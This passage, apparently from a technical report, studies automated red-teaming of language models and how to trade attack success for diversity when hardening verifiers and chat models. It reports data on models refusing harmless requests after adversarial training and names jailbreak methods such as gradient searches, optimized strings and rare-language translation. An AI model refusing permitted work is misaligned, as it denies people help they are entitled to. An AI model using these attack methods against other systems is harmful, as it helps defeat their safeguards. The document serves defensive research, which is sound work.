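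Attacks with the same success rate can require very different amounts of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had no chat training. All three succeeded on every request within ten attempts, but the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests ranged from 9 trillion operations, for prewritten templates, to 59 trillion, for a search that follows the model's gradients. Within a single model, some categories of harm took up to about five times as much computation as others. Covering more weaknesses can therefore require more computation even if the success rate stays the same.

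According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), a model can remain vulnerable because its training covered too few of the inputs it will face, or because the search for each attack was too weak. More varied attacks help with the first problem, and more search effort per attack helps with the second. A model may refuse a heavily optimized attack and still comply when someone translates the same request into a rare language.

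### Why varied attackers usually succeed less often

Suppose an attacker's best exploit works 60% of the time and nine others each work 20% of the time. If the attacker uses all ten equally often instead of only the best one, its success rate falls from 60% to (60 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 24%.

Variety doesn't reduce attack strength if the exploits work equally well. It can even raise the success rate if the attacker would otherwise have settled on a mediocre exploit, which may be why Hong and colleagues' novelty reward raised it against some targets.

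The tradeoff also depends on how variety is rewarded. Song and colleagues reward variety only in attacks whose severity score is above a threshold, so their attacker gets no reward for novel attacks that fail. The attacker succeeded on nearly 99% of the requests in one benchmark within ten attempts, and its diversity score was about twice that of a similarly effective attacker.

Scoring an attacker on whether it succeeds at least once in ten attempts favors variety. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. An attacker that repeats itself may fail all ten times for the same reason.

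### A budget of 1,000 attacks

A simple model shows when a lower success rate is worth accepting. Suppose a verifier has ten weaknesses, and training on 20 successful attacks on a weakness repairs it. Training on fewer than 20 has no effect, and repairing one weakness doesn't affect the others. Each attacker can make 1,000 attempts.

| Attacker | Successes | On the main weakness | On each of the other nine | Weaknesses repaired |
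|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 60% success | 600 | 582 | 2 | 1 |
| Even, 25% success | 250 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Even, 10% success | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The narrow attacker directs 97% of its successes at one weakness, and 562 of them are not needed to repair it. The even attacker with a 25% success rate has fewer than half as many successes but repairs every weakness. At 10%, an even attacker repairs none, so it is worse than the narrow one despite its variety.

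In general, an attacker repairs weakness i if

N · s · qᵢ ≥ 20,

where N is the number of attempts, s is the success rate and qᵢ is the share of successes that exploit weakness i. With 1,000 attempts and ten equal shares, s must be at least 20%. An attacker below that rate should concentrate on fewer weaknesses. With 10% success, it could direct 20 successes at each of five weaknesses and repair those five.

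Allowing more attempts also changes the ranking. With 2,000 attempts, the even attacker with 10% success repairs all ten weaknesses, while the narrow attacker would need 10,000 attempts to do the same. The time each attempt takes therefore matters as much as the success rate. Song and colleagues report that attackers that prompt large commercial models take 2.6 to 3.6 seconds per attack, compared with 0.03 to 0.21 seconds for small trained attackers. A small attacker can therefore make at least 12 times as many attempts in the same time.

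The model leaves out random variation. If an attacker averages 25 successes per weakness, each weakness has about a 13% chance of getting fewer than 20, so training would repair about nine of the ten. A real verifier also improves gradually with each example, rather than all at once at the twentieth.

### When one repair helps with others

The model's strongest assumption is that repairs are independent. Suppose instead that each successful attack on one weakness counts as a fraction t of an example for every other weakness. If weakness i has nᵢ successes out of a total of M, the condition for repairing it becomes

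nᵢ + t(M − nᵢ) ≥ 20.

For the narrow attacker, each neglected weakness has 2 direct examples and 598 indirect ones. Repairing all ten weaknesses requires 2 + 598t ≥ 20, so t must be at least about 3%. The even attacker with 10% success needs 10 + 90t ≥ 20, or a t of about 11%. A small amount of transfer therefore makes the narrow attacker better than the even attacker with 10% success, and as good as the one with 25% success.

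This probably makes the narrow attacker look too good, because its 582 examples would be very similar. If the verifier learns only from the first 100 examples of any weakness, the narrow attacker needs a t of about 16%, more than the weaker even attacker needs. The value of variety depends on how far repairs transfer and how soon similar examples stop helping.

Some evidence suggests that training a model against one set of attacks protects it well against others. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) trained four chat models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to prefer refusals over harmful answers. It varied the number of attack styles in the training data from one to 12 and tested the models on styles and topics left out of training. Adding styles lowered the attacks' success rate in some cases, but not significantly,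 and the number of examples mattered more. However, the test used prewritten attack styles and did not search for new attacks on the trained models.

*MixAT* (2025) found weaker transfer. Training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on persuasive paraphrases cut the success rate of such paraphrases from 87.5% to 2.5%, but the success rate of a search that appends optimized strings to the request fell only from 85% to 55%. The Go program was still open to new attacks within the same family after nine rounds of hardening, which suggests even less transfer.

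Repairing one weakness can also make another worse. For example, training document rerankers on character edits made them more vulnerable to injected sentences. In the model, this would make t negative, and an attacker might then need more than 20 examples of every weakness.

### Choosing the balance

The simplest control is the weight on novelty relative to success, but a weight chosen for one setup may not suit another. Zhao, Xu and colleagues varied the weight on success in Hong and colleagues' method while leaving the novelty weights fixed. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 reduced the success rate from 69% to 44%. Keeping the weight at 0.4 and changing only how the method measures novelty reduced the success rate to 48%.

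Raising the sampling temperature makes the attacker pick less likely options more often. Suppose an attacker uses one exploit 97% of the time and splits the remaining 3% equally among nine others, and all ten work equally well. If the temperature acted on whole exploits, doubling it would replace each probability with its square root and rescale the results. The main exploit's share would fall to 65%, and each of the others would rise from 0.3% to 3.8%. In the budget model, this would repair all ten weaknesses as long as the success rate stayed above 52%. In practice, temperature acts on every token, so it also varies the wording and can make attacks incoherent.

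DiveR-CT treats success as a threshold. In simplified form, its training solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[V(x)] + λ(E[u(y)] − d),

where π is the attacker, V(x) is the novelty reward for attack x, u(y) is the unsafe score of the target's reply, and d is the required average score. The full objective also has terms for entropy, staying close to the base model and avoiding gibberish. The multiplier λ is the weight on success, which training adjusts automatically, so the developer chooses the strength directly.

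The table compares the two controls at similar success rates. Higher numbers mean more variety among the successful attacks.

| Method and setting | Success rate | Variety in wording | Embedding distance | Vendi score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, 1.0 | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Fixed weight, 0.4 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
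| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Fixed weight, 0.3 | 44% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Changing the method while holding success at 87% raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, more than giving up 38 points of success with DiveR-CT did. A developer should therefore try a better search method before accepting a weaker attacker. However, these scores measure only how varied the text of the attacks is.

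Some of the success given up for variety may not have been real, because part of the highest success rates came from exploiting the classifier that the attackers trained against. Zhao, Xu and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier that had not been used in training. The attacker rewarded only for success did much worse under this classifier, and the drop was generally smaller for attackers with lower success targets.

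The hardening test in the same study also favors giving up some success for variety. Training on attacks from the two varied attackers protected the small chat model better, even though those attackers succeeded only about 69% of the time, compared with 89% for the attacker rewarded only for success. He and colleagues also found that the stronger of two attackers can produce the worse training data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues did not train the chat model on attacks from the 0.5 and 0.9 thresholds, so the best setting is unknown.

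A threshold on the average score also has a loophole. If a familiar exploit always scores 1 and failed attacks score 0, an attacker can meet a threshold of 0.7 by repeating the exploit 70% of the time and producing original attacks that fail the rest of the time. Song and colleagues' threshold avoids this because it applies to each attack separately.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

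The defender faces a similar choice once it has several attacks on the same example. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two answers in image classifiers. If Lₖ is the classifier's loss on attack k and there are n attacks, the two training losses for one image are

worst case: max(L₁, …, Lₙ)

average: (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n.

Suppose a verifier has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5 on three corrupted versions of a solution. Worst-case training uses only the third version. Average training weights all three equally, although the verifier already handles the first two well.

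In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, worst-case training and average training performed similarly. They trained classifiers against two kinds of noise, one that changes every pixel slightly and one that concentrates its changes on fewer pixels. When the attacker could choose the more damaging kind for each image, worst-case training gave 61.1% accuracy and average training 59.4%. Classifiers trained on only one kind scored 16.4% and 53.1% on this test.

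The specialists scored 71.0% and 66.2% on their own attacks, and neither approach matched them. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, resisting several kinds of attack usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error. They also proved that in one simple classification task, robustness to one kind of noise requires vulnerability to another. Language models don't necessarily face such a strict conflict, but the proof shows that more varied training can't always produce full robustness.

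Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, use a loss that falls between the worst case and the average. In simplified form, it is

τ · log((1/n) Σ exp(Lᵢ/τ)),

where the sum runs over the attacks in a training batch. Each attack's weight is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ). In the example with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, the weights are 31%, 31% and 39% at τ = 10, and 8%, 9% and 83% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, almost all the weight goes to the third attack.

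On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model, this reweighting cut the average attack success rate from 44% to 21% compared with the same training under equal weights. Moderate reweighting worked best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger reweighting concentrates too much on a few difficult attacks. They also note that reweighting can't protect against kinds of attack missing from the data.

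Worst-case training can itself become narrow. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains a prover more on the groups of mathematics problems it solves least often. A simple version raised the success rate on the worst group from 33.9% to 37.7%, but its training narrowed to about 12 groups. A version that corrects for noisy estimates kept training on about 24 groups and reached 39.6%.

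### What variety costs

Training on more kinds of attack can make a model reject harmless inputs more often. *MixAT* measured this on 250 harmless requests chosen to detect excessive refusals. It also counted how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded with at least one of seven attacks, one of which was sending the request unchanged.

| Attacks used in training | Zephyr: harmless requests answered | Zephyr: harmful requests that succeeded | Llama 3: harmless requests answered | Llama 3: harmful requests that succeeded |
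|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 90% |
| Paraphrases | 94.0% | 77.5% | 84.4% | 70% |
| Shifted embeddings | 50.0% | 67.5% | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Both combined | 74.0% | 15% | 40.0% | 25% |
| Both, plus optimized strings | 56.4% | 7.5% | 47.6% | 15% |

Each kind of attack added to the combined training made both models harder to attack, but the number of kinds doesn't explain how often the models refused harmless requests. Zephyr answered more of these requests after training on paraphrases and shifted embeddings together than after training on shifted embeddings alone. Llama 3 also answered slightly more when optimized strings were added. These refusals seem to depend more on which attacks developers include and how strongly they train on them.

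The reweighting method had equally uneven effects. It lowered the share of 40 harmless questions that the model answered from 97.5% to 95% on Mistral, but from 97.5% to 47.5% on Zephyr, where it also reduced attack success from 23% to 12%.

Models probably refuse unnecessarily because they learn to refuse harmless phrases that appear in the attacks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts such phrases and builds harmless training requests around them. This reduced unnecessary refusals with far fewer examples than general instructions required. For a verifier, the equivalent would be to pair every kind of wrong solution with correct solutions that look similar.

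Training against varied attacks can also require more capacity than a model has. The image classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on their training data but did much worse on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the classifiers memorized examples because they could not find features that resisted both attacks. Larger models may do better. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger language models needed fewer attacks but more computation to become robust, and their defenses often worked better against a new kind of attack. In the budget model, a larger verifier might need fewer than 20 examples per weakness.

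Varied attacks also waste training if they are too weak. *MixAT* tested this by generating every attack against the original model instead of the one in training. The share of harmful requests that succeeded against the hardened Llama 3 then rose from 25% to 52.5%. Stronger attacks slow training, however. Using optimized strings for just 10% of Zephyr's training attacks lengthened training from about two hours to 16 on the same type of processor, while the number of harmful requests that succeeded fell from six to three.

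Wrong labels become a bigger problem as the success rate falls. If a judge mistakes 5% of failed attacks for successes, the attackers in the budget model produce these training sets:

| Attacker | Real successes | False successes | Share of training data that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 60% success | 600 | 20 | 3% |
| Even, 25% success | 250 | 37.5 | 13% |
| Even, 10% success | 100 | 45 | 31% |

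A false success in a verifier's training data may be a correct solution labeled as wrong, which teaches the verifier to reject good work. In mathematics, known answers prevent many of these mistakes. Judges of chat models' replies are less reliable. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the classifier they used to judge replies agreed with people 78% of the time, though the people agreed with one another only 75% of the time.

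Provers vary widely in how well they tolerate wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still learned mathematics with up to 70% of the answers replaced, while Llama models did worse at 50%. A verifier learns directly from the labels, so it might be less tolerant.

### What to record

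A developer can compare settings by recording how many successful attacks exploit each weakness, how many new weaknesses the search finds per unit of computation, and how often the retrained verifier rejects correct work. The hypothetical example below compares three success thresholds for the same attacker.

| Threshold | Success rate | Weaknesses with at least 20 successes | Processor hours | Weaknesses per 10 hours | False rejections after training |
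|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6 | 12 | 5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 3 | 15 | 2 | 12% |

The middle setting is best here, though the first would rank highest by success rate and the last probably would by variety of the text.

Deciding which attacks exploit the same weakness is the hard part. A developer could run the retraining test on a sample of attacks and label the rest by their similarity to the tested ones. Recording false rejections separately for each style of correct solution also helps, because the average can be acceptable even when the verifier now rejects almost every solution in one style.

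These records can also guide how to divide the budget among kinds of attack during training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which studies neural networks in general, uses a rule that favors the most useful kinds of attack but keeps trying the others. For a verifier, an attack could count as useful if it exposes a weakness that still has fewer than 20 examples.
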